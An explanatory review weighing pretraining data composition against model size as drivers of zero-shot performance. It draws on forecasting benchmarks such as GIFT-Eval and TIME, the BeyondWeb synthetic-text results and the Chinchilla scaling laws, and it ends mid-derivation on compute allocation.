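# Pretraining Data Composition and Model Size as Drivers of Zero-Shot Performance

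## Zero-shot performance, model size and data composition

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that a developer trains once on a broad collection of data and many people then use for different tasks. This large initial training run is called pretraining, and the data used for it is the pretraining corpus. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers in the network that determine its output for a given input, and the model's size is the number of parameters. During pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's error on batches of examples from the corpus.

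Zero-shot performance is how well a pretrained model does on a task or dataset without having its weights updated for it. The alternative is fine-tuning, a further and usually much shorter round of training on data from the task itself. Much of the appeal of foundation models is that users can skip this step. A shop with eighteen months of sales records has too little data to train a good forecasting model, but it can use them as input to a pretrained one.

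Model size and the composition of the pretraining corpus, meaning which sources it includes and in what proportions, both strongly affect zero-shot performance. Corpora increasingly combine real data, recorded from the world, with synthetic data, produced by a program or another model, and the shares of each make up the real-synthetic ratio. Researchers disagree about whether size or composition does more for zero-shot performance, and some argue that the best mix depends on size. The question matters in practice because a larger model takes more computation to train and to run, whereas a better data mix does not increase the computation needed to run the model.

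The most direct experiments come from time-series forecasting, where the models are small enough for one team to retrain repeatedly. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve forecasting models with between 11 million and 500 million parameters, whereas a large language model has many billions. A full pretraining run in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (Wen, Gifford and colleagues, 2026) took about 13 hours on 96 older graphics processors, so the team could change one factor at a time and retrain.

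### Zero-shot use in forecasting, images and language

In forecasting, the user supplies the history of a series and the model returns its continuation. The model that Wen and colleagues trained takes in up to 8,192 values at once, in blocks of 16 consecutive values, and its weights stay fixed throughout. For each future step it predicts 99 quantiles, the values that the outcome should fall below with probabilities of 1, 2 and so on up to 99 per cent. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, compare the history to a language model's prompt. They add that forecasting is harder in several ways, because series differ in scale, sampling frequency and seasonal pattern.

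Zero-shot image classification sorts images using the names of the classes, without training a classifier for them. A developer pretrains two networks together on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for text, and training brings the numbers for matching images and captions close together. To sort bird photographs, the user writes "a photo of a heron" and "a photo of a stork" and assigns each photograph to the text whose numbers are closest to its own. OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, is the best-known model of this kind.

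A language model needs only a description of the task in words, such as "translate this sentence" or "decide whether this review is favourable". The user can also include a few solved examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. This doesn't change the model's weights either, but language researchers usually reserve "zero-shot" for prompts without solved examples.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

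A claim that "more data helped" can refer to quite different changes. In an invented example, a model with 10 million parameters trains on a corpus of 1,000 time series, 800 real and 200 synthetic. Training draws 50,000 series in total, so each series is used 50 times on average. The table changes one part of this setup at a time.

| Change | Real series | Synthetic series | Distinct series | Series drawn in training | Parameters |
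|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10 million |
| Composition | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10 million |
| Distinct examples | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 | 50,000 | 10 million |
| Training budget | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Model size | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 20 million |

The training budget is the amount of data the model processes, counting repeats. Doubling the number of distinct series under the same budget halves the number of passes per series from 50 to 25, while doubling the budget for the original number of series raises it to 100. The last row also changes the amount of computation, because a model with twice the parameters needs roughly twice the arithmetic to process the same amount of data.

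Experiments seldom change only one cell of such a table. Wen and colleagues started with about 4.5 million real series from 132 datasets and added 10 million synthetic series and 4 million mixtures of real ones, which changed the proportions and quadrupled the number of distinct series. They kept the budget fixed at 100,000 training steps of 2,048 series each, about 205 million draws, so each synthetic series drawn replaced a real one. They acknowledge that their data comparisons change volume, composition and exposure to the test domains together.

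The proportions in a corpus can also differ greatly from those in training. Wen and colleagues pick a dataset, with equal probability for all but the smallest, and then a series within it. If the 10 million synthetic series counted as one dataset among more than a hundred, they would make up over half of the stored series but only about one per cent of the draws. A reported real-synthetic ratio could describe either proportion, so readers need to know which.

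### Kinds of synthetic data

Four kinds of synthetic data recur in the literature:

- Random processes: a program generates series from a mathematical recipe with randomly chosen settings, as the KernelSynth procedure does.
- Mixtures of real series: a program blends several recorded series into a new one, as TSMixup does.
- Machine-written text: a language model rephrases existing documents or writes new ones.
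- Generated images: an image model produces pictures, typically from written descriptions.

Mixtures are hard to classify as real or synthetic, because a program makes them but every value is derived from recorded data. Wen and colleagues call theirs "augmented" rather than synthetic. Their 18.5 million series are about 24 per cent real if the mixtures count as synthetic, and about 46 per cent real if they do not.

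### How new a test is

Test data can be new to a model to different degrees. Suppose the pretraining corpus contains the hourly electricity consumption of 300 households in one city. Later data from one of those households is the least new, because the model has already processed the earlier part of the same series. A 301st household in that city is a new series from a known dataset, with the same climate, the same holidays and probably the same make of meter. Consumption records from another country are a new dataset from a known domain, energy. If the corpus holds only energy and traffic records, hospital admissions belong to a new domain.

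A benchmark can include datasets that some models saw in pretraining and others did not. AutoGluon's *Forecast evaluation leaderboard* ranks models on 27 datasets that the developers of the Chronos forecasting models excluded from their pretraining corpus, but some competing models were pretrained on some of those datasets.

Chen and Wang use "zero-shot" for forecasting without estimating any parameters on the target series, and treat whether pretraining excluded that series as a separate question. Zero-shot use also does not imply that the test is out-of-distribution, meaning drawn from a different distribution than the pretraining data. A model whose pretraining data includes a hundred hourly electricity datasets may forecast another one without any weight updates, but the new series has the same daily and weekly cycles as the old ones. A test can also be out-of-distribution without being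 zero-shot. For example, an airline could fine-tune a model on its own bookings up to 2019 and then use it to forecast bookings in the spring of 2020.

A new domain may not bring new patterns either. Qiao and colleagues observe that series from different domains and sampling frequencies often behave alike, so they also group their test series by measured features such as trend strength and the stability of the seasonal cycle. For example, hospital admissions with a strong weekly cycle may resemble traffic on one road more closely than traffic on another road does. A separate measure, effective robustness, assesses how well a model handles a real distribution shift by comparing its accuracy on the shifted test with the accuracy expected from its standard test result.

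### Measuring forecast error

Forecasting benchmarks mostly rely on two error measures. The mean absolute scaled error, MASE, scores a single predicted value per time step. It divides the average size of the forecast's errors by the average change between observations one season apart:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|y_{n+h}-\hat{y}_{n+h}\right|}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}\left|y_t-y_{t-m}\right|}$$

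Here $n$ is the length of the history, $H$ the number of steps to forecast, $m$ the length of a season, $y$ an observed value and $\hat{y}$ a forecast. Dividing by the denominator removes the units, so errors in megawatts can be compared with errors in hospital beds. Wen and colleagues write the formula with a lag of one step, whereas the evaluation code in Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-Eval* repository takes the season length as a setting.

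The continuous ranked probability score, CRPS, scores a whole forecast distribution. In practice benchmarks approximate it from quantiles. Suppose a model's 90 per cent quantile for tomorrow is 100. If the outcome is 110, the penalty is 0.9 times the miss of 10, which is 9. If the outcome is 90, the penalty is only 0.1 times 10, or 1, because a 90 per cent quantile is supposed to lie above most outcomes. CRPS doubles these penalties, averages them over $K$ quantile levels $\tau_k$, and divides by the total size of the observed values:

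$$\text{CRPS} \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{2\sum_t\left(\tau_k-\mathbb{1}[y_t<\hat{q}_{t}^{(\tau_k)}]\right)\left(y_t-\hat{q}_{t}^{(\tau_k)}\right)}{\sum_t|y_t|}$$

Here $\hat{q}_{t}^{(\tau_k)}$ is the forecast quantile, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. When a forecast puts all its probability on one value and the levels are spaced evenly around one half, the average of the doubled penalties equals the absolute error. In this sense, CRPS extends absolute error to distributions.

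Some series are harder to forecast than others, and a raw average of errors over datasets mostly reflects the hard ones. Benchmarks therefore divide a model's error on each task by the error of the seasonal-naive forecast, which repeats the last season. With a daily cycle, for example, the forecast for 3 p.m. tomorrow is the value at 3 p.m. today. The result is the normalised error, which is below 1 when the model beats the seasonal-naive forecast. The benchmark then takes the geometric mean of the $n$ normalised errors, which is the $n$-th root of their product.

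In an invented example with two datasets, the model has a MASE of 0.9 on the first and the seasonal-naive forecast has 1.2, so the normalised error is 0.75. On the second, the model has 2.4 and seasonal-naive has 2.0, so the normalised error is 1.2. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.75 × 1.2, or about 0.95, which makes the model about 5 per cent better than seasonal-naive. The raw averages make the model look worse, at 1.65 against 1.60, because the harder dataset dominates them. The geometric mean also treats gains and losses symmetrically, which is one of the reasons Qiao and colleagues give for using it. A model with half the baseline's error on one task and twice the baseline's error on another scores 1, whereas an arithmetic mean would give 1.25 and rank the model below the baseline.

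A good score does not guarantee a useful forecast. Qiao and colleagues show a forecast by Google's TimesFM 2.5 that had a favourable MASE of 0.662 but missed every spike that gave the series its shape. They note that models tend to produce nearly flat lines on highly variable series, and flat lines can score well.

### The GIFT-Eval and TIME benchmarks

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) has become the standard test for forecasting foundation models. The first version drew on 23 source datasets with about 144,000 series from seven domains: economics and finance, energy, healthcare, nature, sales, transport, and web and cloud operations. Sampling intervals run from ten seconds to a year. Each of the 97 test cases is one combination of dataset, sampling frequency and forecast length. Wen and colleagues count 55 datasets in the same 97 cases, probably because they treat the same data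 at two frequencies as two datasets.

For most datasets, Aksu and colleagues set a short forecast length, a medium one ten times as long and a long one fifteen times as long. They held back the last 10 per cent of each dataset for testing and scored forecasts over consecutive, non-overlapping windows. They also released a separate pretraining corpus of about 230 billion observations, which contains no test data and supplies the real series in Wen and colleagues' experiments. In the original paper they measured point forecasts by percentage error, but the maintainers of the public leaderboard, *GIFT-Eval*, later changed to MASE and the geometric mean.

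That mean weights every case equally, regardless of how many series it contains. The 60-, 600- and 900-step cases use the same 22 series, recorded every ten seconds, while the 18-step forecasts use 48,000 series. Chen and Wang computed normalised quantile losses, the benchmark's form of CRPS, from July 2026 result files. The classical statistical method Auto-ARIMA scored 0.912, and the foundation models Moirai-2.0, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 scored 0.516, 0.490 and 0.485. The new methods score far better than the old ones, but the leading models are so close that a change of one or two hundredths can reorder the top of the table.

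The leaderboard's definition of "zero-shot" is stricter than the one based on weights alone. According to the update log of the *GIFT-Eval Time Series Forecasting Leaderboard*, since August 2025 a model earns the tag only if its developers used neither the test data nor the training split, which consists of earlier stretches of the test datasets. Under these rules, training a model on the earlier stretches does not count as leakage, but it disqualifies the model from the tag. For example, nobody tunes Moirai-2.0's weights to each dataset before forecasting, but Chen and Wang report that its corpus includes observations from those training splits.

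Qiao and colleagues built the TIME benchmark because they feared that the usual public datasets, many of them years old, were already in large pretraining corpora. They gathered 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, from government portals, industrial and academic partners, open repositories and forecasting competitions, and screened them for errors and redundant series using automatic checks and human review. The benchmark covers eight domains and 98 tasks, where a task is a dataset paired with a forecast length. They chose the lengths to suit the application, with three for high-frequency data and one for slow or short series. Scoring follows GIFT-Eval, with MASE and CRPS each taken relative to seasonal-naive and combined by geometric mean. The ranking of the models changed when they averaged over individual series instead of tasks, and they regard the right level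 of averaging as an open question.

### Power laws and compute-equivalent gain

Claims about model size usually take the form of a power law, a relation in which error falls by the same percentage every time some input grows by the same factor:

$$E = a\,N^{-\alpha}$$

In the power law $E = aN^{-\alpha}$, $E$ is the error, $N$ the input, for example the number of parameters, $a$ a constant and $\alpha$ the exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the parameters multiplies the error by $2^{-0.1}$, about 0.93, whatever the model's initial size. Halving the error takes $2^{10}$, roughly a thousand, times as many parameters, compared with four times as many for an exponent of 0.5. Researchers plot such results on logarithmic axes because taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. Goldstein, in *scaling laws*, describes the loss of language models as following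 such lines over many orders of magnitude. Because some noise in any data is unpredictable, researchers often fit the law only to the error above the minimum set by that noise.

The compute-equivalent gain is an attempt to measure improvements in data and increases in model size in a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it as $C'/C$, where $C$ is the compute (the total number of arithmetic operations) of a training run that includes the improvement, and $C'$ is the compute a run without it would need to perform equally well.

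Suppose a baseline model reaches a normalised error of 0.80 with 100 units of compute, and adding synthetic data to its corpus lowers the error to 0.72 at the same compute. If the baseline's error falls as a power law in compute with exponent 0.1, the baseline would need $100 \times (0.80/0.72)^{10} \approx 287$ units to reach 0.72. The compute-equivalent gain of the synthetic data is then about 2.9.

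Davidson and colleagues devised the measure for improvements that come after pretraining, and their estimates depend heavily on the test. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, a few solved examples in the prompt were worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute, but the figure was lower on other benchmarks. The definition assumes that both runs use their compute as efficiently as possible, since a badly tuned baseline inflates the gain. The gain can also change with scale, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats it as a function $f(C)$, where $C$ is now the baseline's compute and the improved recipe matches the baseline's performance with $C/f(C)$. In the invented example, $f(287)$ is 2.87. If synthetic data helps large models less than small ones, $f$ falls as $C$ grows, and a gain measured on a small run will overstate what the same data would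 do for a large one.

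## The view that data composition matters more than size

Forecasters of AI progress usually explain why models improve by measuring the growth in compute and attributing the rest to "algorithmic progress". *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay written from experience in the field, argues that much of this remainder comes from better training data, which the label hides, and that analysts who look only at scale give scale the credit for it.

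The essay's main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2, two language models with nearly the same architecture and training setup. Qwen3 performs far better, and the author attributes almost all of the difference to its datasets, which are larger and much closer to the tasks people test models on. The author also argues that a model the size of GPT-4 trained on GPT-3's data would do substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark, even if someone could stretch that data to GPT-4's volume. No developer has released such a model, so outsiders see only that the bigger model performed better.

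The author admits to having no detailed evidence ("just vibes"). He or she defines "high quality" data as data aligned with the tasks people want models to do or, "cynically: the evals". Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but nobody tests models on them. The claim is therefore about performance on the tests people run.

### A plain Transformer for forecasting

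The evidence from time-series forecasting is more controlled. Leading forecasting models differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so comparing their scores can't show which difference mattered. Wen and colleagues instead took a standard architecture with no special features for forecasting and changed its training one part at a time.

Their model is a patch Transformer, a type of network that processes a sequence of items through a stack of layers. In each layer, every item can draw on information from the others. Here each item is a patch, or block of 16 values. A full window contains 512 patches, covering both the history and the stretch to forecast.

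The model first subtracts the mean of the visible values and divides by their standard deviation, which puts a series in megawatts and a series in hospital beds on a common scale. It then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which leaves small values almost unchanged and compresses large ones, limiting the influence of outliers. A small network turns each patch into a list of 1,024 numbers, the model's width. Twenty layers process these lists, and a final network converts them into quantiles for each time step.

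In training, the model predicts the values of the 40 per cent of patches hidden from it, using the quantile loss that underlies CRPS. To forecast, it treats the future as another hidden stretch and fills it in with a single pass. According to IBM's *Granite TimeSeries PatchTST-FM Model Card*, the full-size version has about 260 million parameters, about 250 million of them in the Transformer layers.

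### The composition experiment

The full corpus combines real series, mixtures of real series and synthetic series generated by KernelSynth. KernelSynth draws random curves from kernels, which are rules for how strongly the values at two points in time are correlated. Wen and colleagues chose mostly periodic kernels, so many of their synthetic series repeat in cycles.

They trained the same architecture on three versions of this corpus, each time for 100,000 steps. The scores are normalised errors on GIFT-Eval.

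| Pretraining data | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSynth only | 0.832 | 0.584 |
| Real series only | 0.790 | 0.542 |
| Real series, KernelSynth and mixtures | 0.712 | 0.483 |

Training on real data alone gave a CRPS about 7 per cent lower than training on synthetic data alone, and combining the two lowered it by about another 11 per cent. MASE was about 10 per cent lower with the combination than with real data alone. These differences are large for this benchmark, where Moirai-2.0, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 lie within about 0.03 of one another. The plain Transformer would trail all three if trained on real data alone, but it matches the best of them when trained on the full corpus, with the same model size and number of series processed.

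Wen and colleagues explain the result by arguing that real series contain noise and shifting behaviour that a program can't easily imitate, while synthetic series fill the gaps between the real datasets. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. No run combines real data with KernelSynth alone or with mixtures alone, so the 11 per cent could come mostly from either source. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary the proportions, so the experiment shows that adding the two extra sources helped, but not which real-synthetic ratio works best.

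The combined corpus's CRPS also changed between versions of the paper, from 0.492 in February 2026 to 0.483 in the later revision, while the scores of the two single-source runs stayed the same. The conclusion holds in both versions, since the gain over real data alone was already 9 per cent in the earlier one. However, the change of 0.009 is larger than the gap between TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2.

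### Size, context and masking in the same model

Wen and colleagues didn't find that size was unimportant. They ran two sweeps, one over the width of the model and one over the number of layers. A standard Transformer layer has roughly 12 times the square of its width in parameters. For 20 layers of width 1,024 that gives about 252 million, in line with IBM's count. The same formula gives approximate sizes for the other models in the sweeps:

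| Sweep | Setting | Parameters in the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Width, with 20 layers | 384 | 35 million |
| | 512 | 63 million |
| | 768 | 142 million |
| | 1,024 | 252 million |
| Depth, with width 1,024 | 4 layers | 50 million |
| | 8 layers | 101 million |
| | 12 layers | 151 million |
| | 20 layers | 252 million |

Error fell steadily as the models grew, with no sign of levelling off at the largest size. At similar parameter counts, deep and narrow models beat shallow and wide ones. For example, a model with 20 layers of width 768 forecasts better than one with 12 layers of width 1,024, despite having slightly fewer parameters. So even in a study that supports the data-first view, adding parameters reliably improved performance.

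Every model in the sweeps processed the same number of series, so the larger ones used more computation. Each point comes from a single training run, and Wen and colleagues warn against reading the curves as a universal scaling law.

They also varied the training method. A longer input window helped, mainly in the last doubling. CRPS fell from 0.500 with 2,048 values to 0.497 with 4,096 and 0.480 with 8,192. Series with long seasons gained most, because a short window may contain only part of a cycle, which can look like a trend.

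How the patches were hidden mattered more. If the hidden patches are scattered, the model can often guess a hidden value from its immediate neighbours on both sides. Hiding eight patches in a row (128 values) forces the model to continue the pattern of the series, which is much closer to forecasting. Scattered hiding gave a CRPS of 0.514, blocks of four patches 0.482 and blocks of eight 0.480.

| Change | CRPS before | CRPS after | Reduction |
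|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only, to the full corpus | 0.542 | 0.483 | 10.9% |
| Scattered hiding, to blocks of eight patches | 0.514 | 0.480 | 6.6% |
| Window of 2,048 values, to 8,192 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 4.0% |
| 9 predicted quantiles, to 99 | 0.482 | 0.480 | 0.4% |

The last three rows end at 0.480 because those runs used a corpus that overlaps some of the test datasets, so only the reductions are comparable across the table. Composition has the largest effect of the four. In the February version of the paper, Wen and colleagues summed up their main chart by writing that "scaling in pretraining data is the primary driver of performance". Neither that wording nor the experiment separates volume from composition.

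### What a plain architecture proves about the others

Wen and colleagues also argue that if a generic Transformer with a good corpus matches specialised models, the special features of those models may have contributed less than their developers thought. A writer in Red Hat Research Quarterly (Red Hat is an IBM subsidiary) is blunter, saying that many architectural innovations of the past two years have probably received "credit that belongs to differences in data and training".

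The match is well supported. Wen and colleagues resampled GIFT-Eval's test cases 10,000 times and computed the ratio of their plain Transformer's CRPS to that of its strongest rivals. The ratio was 0.995 against Chronos-2 (95 per cent interval 0.965 to 1.022) and 0.985 against TimesFM-2.5 (0.958 to 1.012). Both intervals include 1, so the benchmark can't distinguish the model from either rival. The model was also on a par with both on the TIME benchmark. The Red Hat article's claim that it is ahead of TimesFM-2.5 "by a small margin" goes beyond what these intervals support.

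The implications of this match are less clear because the plain Transformer is also the largest of the three models. Wen and colleagues report 260 million parameters for their model, 200 million for TimesFM-2.5 and 120 million for Chronos-2. A sceptic could say that the generic architecture needed more than twice as many parameters to match Chronos-2.

FlowState, one of Wen and colleagues' comparison models and also from IBM, is another difficulty for the data-first view. It has only 9.1 million parameters and was trained on real data alone, from the same public collection that Wen and colleagues used, yet it forecasts well. Its state-space architecture carries a running summary of the series forward in time, and a scaling factor adjusts for how often the series was sampled. Wen and colleagues acknowledge the result and suggest more research on this design. Part of what the plain Transformer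 learned from synthetic data, such as how to recognise the same cycle at different sampling rates, may be built into FlowState's design. If so, the value of a data mix depends on the architecture, and the 11 per cent figure applies to one architecture only.

### Recipes and corpora from 2019 to 2025

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* proposes a test of where the gains in language models come from. It would train a 2022 architecture and training recipe and a 2025 architecture and training recipe on data from each year, using the same compute. The paper predicts that the gains would come "very substantially" from the datasets.

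Two researchers published a larger version of this test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one openly published model recipe and one public text corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText collects web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, while UltraFineWeb is a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. The researchers trained combinations of recipe and corpus at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Because the training texts differed, they couldn't compare the models by their error on one shared text, so they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

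In this experiment, a recipe covers the architecture, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), the starting values of the weights, the learning-rate schedule and similar choices, but not the parameter count. For every combination and budget, the researchers tried several model sizes and used the one that made the best use of the compute. The experiment therefore compares data with architecture and training method, not with model size.

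At 10¹⁹ operations, the 2025 corpus gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the 2019 corpus, so a developer who kept the 2019 recipe but switched to the 2025 corpus could reach the old score with a twelfth of the compute. The 2025 recipe gave a gain of 3.7 over the 2019 recipe.

The later corpora probably did better mainly because of which documents they contained, not because they were larger. Under the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or a piece of one), 10¹⁹ operations are enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText, the oldest corpus, has about 9 billion tokens, enough for the run without much repetition.

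The researchers also did one training run for each of the 49 pairs of recipe and corpus, at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. An additive model, in which each recipe and each corpus adds a fixed number of points to the score, explained 88 per cent of the variance. With only one run per pair, the remaining 12 per cent includes noise as well as any effect of particular recipes suiting particular corpora.

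The compute gains from a newer corpus and a newer recipe don't multiply. If they did, moving from the 2019 corpus and recipe to the 2025 ones would be equivalent to 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times the compute. The researchers measured a joint gain of 1.57 a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years. The 2025 recipe therefore adds a factor of only about 1.25 for a developer who already has the 2025 corpus, while the 2025 corpus adds a factor of about 4 for one who already has the 2025 recipe. The corpus contributes more than the recipe whichever is updated first.

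On OLMES, The Pile, which combines 22 sources including research papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers attribute this to OLMES testing knowledge in ordinary English web prose, which patents and code help little with. The order might well be different on a programming benchmark. The researchers also caution that their runs were very small and that the advantage of better data may shrink in large models.

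### A 3-billion-parameter model that beat an 8-billion-parameter one

In *BeyondWeb* (2025), Maini, Dorna and colleagues at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, directly compared the effects of data and parameter count. They produced synthetic text by having a language model rewrite web documents in many formats and styles, such as questions and answers. They then trained models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each. The baseline corpus was RedPajama, a lightly filtered collection of web text. The other corpora were 60 per cent RedPajama and 40 per cent synthetic text, measured in tokens. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over 14 benchmarks with and without solved examples in the prompt.

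| Pretraining data | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| With web text rewritten as questions and answers | 55.3 | 58.4 |
| With Cosmopedia | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| With Nemotron-Synth | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| With BeyondWeb | 60.8 | 63.7 |

The 3-billion-parameter model trained with BeyondWeb scored 60.8, ahead of the 8-billion-parameter model trained with Cosmopedia at 58.6. Without solved examples in the prompt, the scores were 58.8 and 56.8. Going from 3 to 8 billion parameters on the same corpus added 2.3 to 3.1 points, while switching from RedPajama alone to the BeyondWeb mix added 7.3 points for the smaller model and 7.1 for the larger. Within this range, better data helped the larger model about as much as the smaller one. With BeyondWeb, the 8-billion-parameter model reached RedPajama's final score after 23.2 billion tokens, 7.7 times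 fewer than RedPajama took.

DatologyAI has a commercial interest in this result. Maini and colleagues write that their curation platform "serves as our product", and the company's announcement, *BeyondWeb*, invites firms that want to train models "faster, better, or smaller" to get in touch. The paper only outlines the rewriting method, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat.

Some of the design favours the baselines, however, because the team tuned the training settings only on RedPajama and then used them for BeyondWeb. Other choices help the headline result. Cosmopedia, a set of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a language model, has only about 27 billion tokens. It supplied 40 per cent of a 180-billion-token budget, or 72 billion tokens, so the models went through it almost three times. The 3-billion-parameter BeyondWeb model scored 60.8, narrowly below the 61.1 of the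 8-billion-parameter model trained on Nemotron-Synth, a much larger synthetic corpus from Nvidia that needed no repeating.

### The argument premise by premise

Put together, the case for data first runs roughly as follows:

1. With model size and training budget fixed, changing the pretraining corpus changes zero-shot performance a great deal.
2. The increases in size that a developer could make instead would improve performance less.
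3. Developers can still make corpus changes of this kind, because they have not yet used up the available improvements.
4. The benchmarks measure the performance that users want.

From these it follows that a developer who wants better zero-shot performance should work on the corpus before adding parameters.

The best-supported part of this view is that the pretraining corpus affects performance when model size is fixed. Wen and colleagues found this effect in forecasting and DatologyAI found it in language, using different kinds of data and different tests. The recipe-and-corpus experiment is consistent with both findings, although that experiment also varied model size.

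Whether better data can still improve a model depends on the data a developer starts with. The public corpora of 2019 to 2025 are mostly better selections from the same web crawl, and a developer can remove the bad pages only once. The BeyondWeb scores suggest that synthetic data can provide further improvements, at least for models with up to 8 billion parameters.

One objection to the benchmark premise is that better data may just be data that resembles the test. Maini and colleagues raised the share of conversational text in a corpus from under 4 to 50 per cent, to bring its style closer to the tests' question-and-answer format, and accuracy with solved examples rose by only 0.9 points, from 43.2 to 44.1. Matching the format therefore explains little of a seven-point gain. It is harder to rule out that the subject matter of a corpus suits the test, and the Pile's poor showing on OLMES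 suggests that this effect can be large. Under the essay's definition of quality, this is not an objection, because data is good when it is close to the tasks people care about. But it does limit how well a benchmark gain predicts performance on a task that no benchmark covers.

The weakest premise is that increasing model size would improve performance less than changing the data. Size and data composition have no common scale, so the comparison depends on how large a change the experimenter makes to each. In the BeyondWeb table, switching a 3-billion-parameter model from RedPajama to BeyondWeb adds 7.3 points, while keeping RedPajama and moving to 8 billion parameters adds 3.1. If the 3-billion-parameter model starts with Nemotron-Synth instead, switching to BeyondWeb adds 2.0 points and moving to the larger model adds 2.3. Data has the larger effect when the starting corpus is poor, as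 a lightly filtered web crawl is by current standards.

The 8-billion-parameter model needs about 2.7 times as much computation as the 3-billion-parameter one, in both training and use. This is a reason to improve the data rather than enlarge the model, even where the gains are equal. But generating billions of tokens of synthetic text also takes computation, which the 180-billion-token budget doesn't include.

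In forecasting, the missing evidence is a size sweep on real data alone. Wen and colleagues varied model size only on corpora that contained real, synthetic and mixed series. Their model trained only on real series had a CRPS of 0.542. If its error falls with size as steadily as the others' did, a larger model trained only on real series would also reach 0.483, but nobody in this debate has measured the slope that determines how much larger it would need to be. If its error levels off early because the real corpus lacks patterns that more parameters can't supply, the data-first view is right about forecasting in a much stronger sense than the present evidence shows. The full-width run on real series already exists, so completing the width sweep would take only three more training runs.

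## The view that larger models reliably do better

The case for size rests on experiments that train many models of different sizes on different amounts of the same corpus. Language researchers ran such experiments in 2020 and 2022, though forecasting researchers have not yet done so on real data alone. The formulas fitted to the language results let a developer estimate a large model's error before paying to train it. Supporters of this view value that predictability as much as the gain. A search for better data may find nothing, while adding parameters to a well-tuned model should lower its error by an amount the developer can work out in advance.

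### Loss, parameters and tokens

In pretraining, a language model predicts the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, averaged over every position in the text. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of $e^{-2}$, about 14 per cent.

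Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential scaling laws for this loss in 2020. According to *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, they trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens and found that loss fell as a power law in both quantities. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives the exponents as 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for tokens, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 per cent and doubling the tokens by about 6.

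Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise in 2022 with more than 400 models. Their formula is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model they trained to test it:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The published coefficients are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $\alpha = 0.34$, $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too few tokens.

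Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model, $N^{0.34}$ is about 4,870 and $D^{0.28}$ is about 2,520, so the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or 1.937. The table shows the formula's loss for Chinchilla with one quantity doubled, and for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that took nearly as much compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
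| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Twice the parameters | 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.066 | 0.163 | 1.919 |
| Twice the tokens | 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.083 | 0.134 | 1.908 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |

Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but a higher loss, because it trained on about a fifth as many tokens. In this formula, a larger model reliably does better only if it trains on at least as many tokens. Even then, doubling Chinchilla's parameters lowers its total loss by less than 1 per cent, although it lowers the part above $E$, the only part a developer can reduce, by 7 per cent.

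### How to divide a compute budget

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a run needs about $C = 6ND$ operations. For a fixed budget, every extra parameter means fewer tokens. The lowest loss comes at the split where a 1 per cent increase in parameters and a 1 per cent increase in tokens would help equally:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

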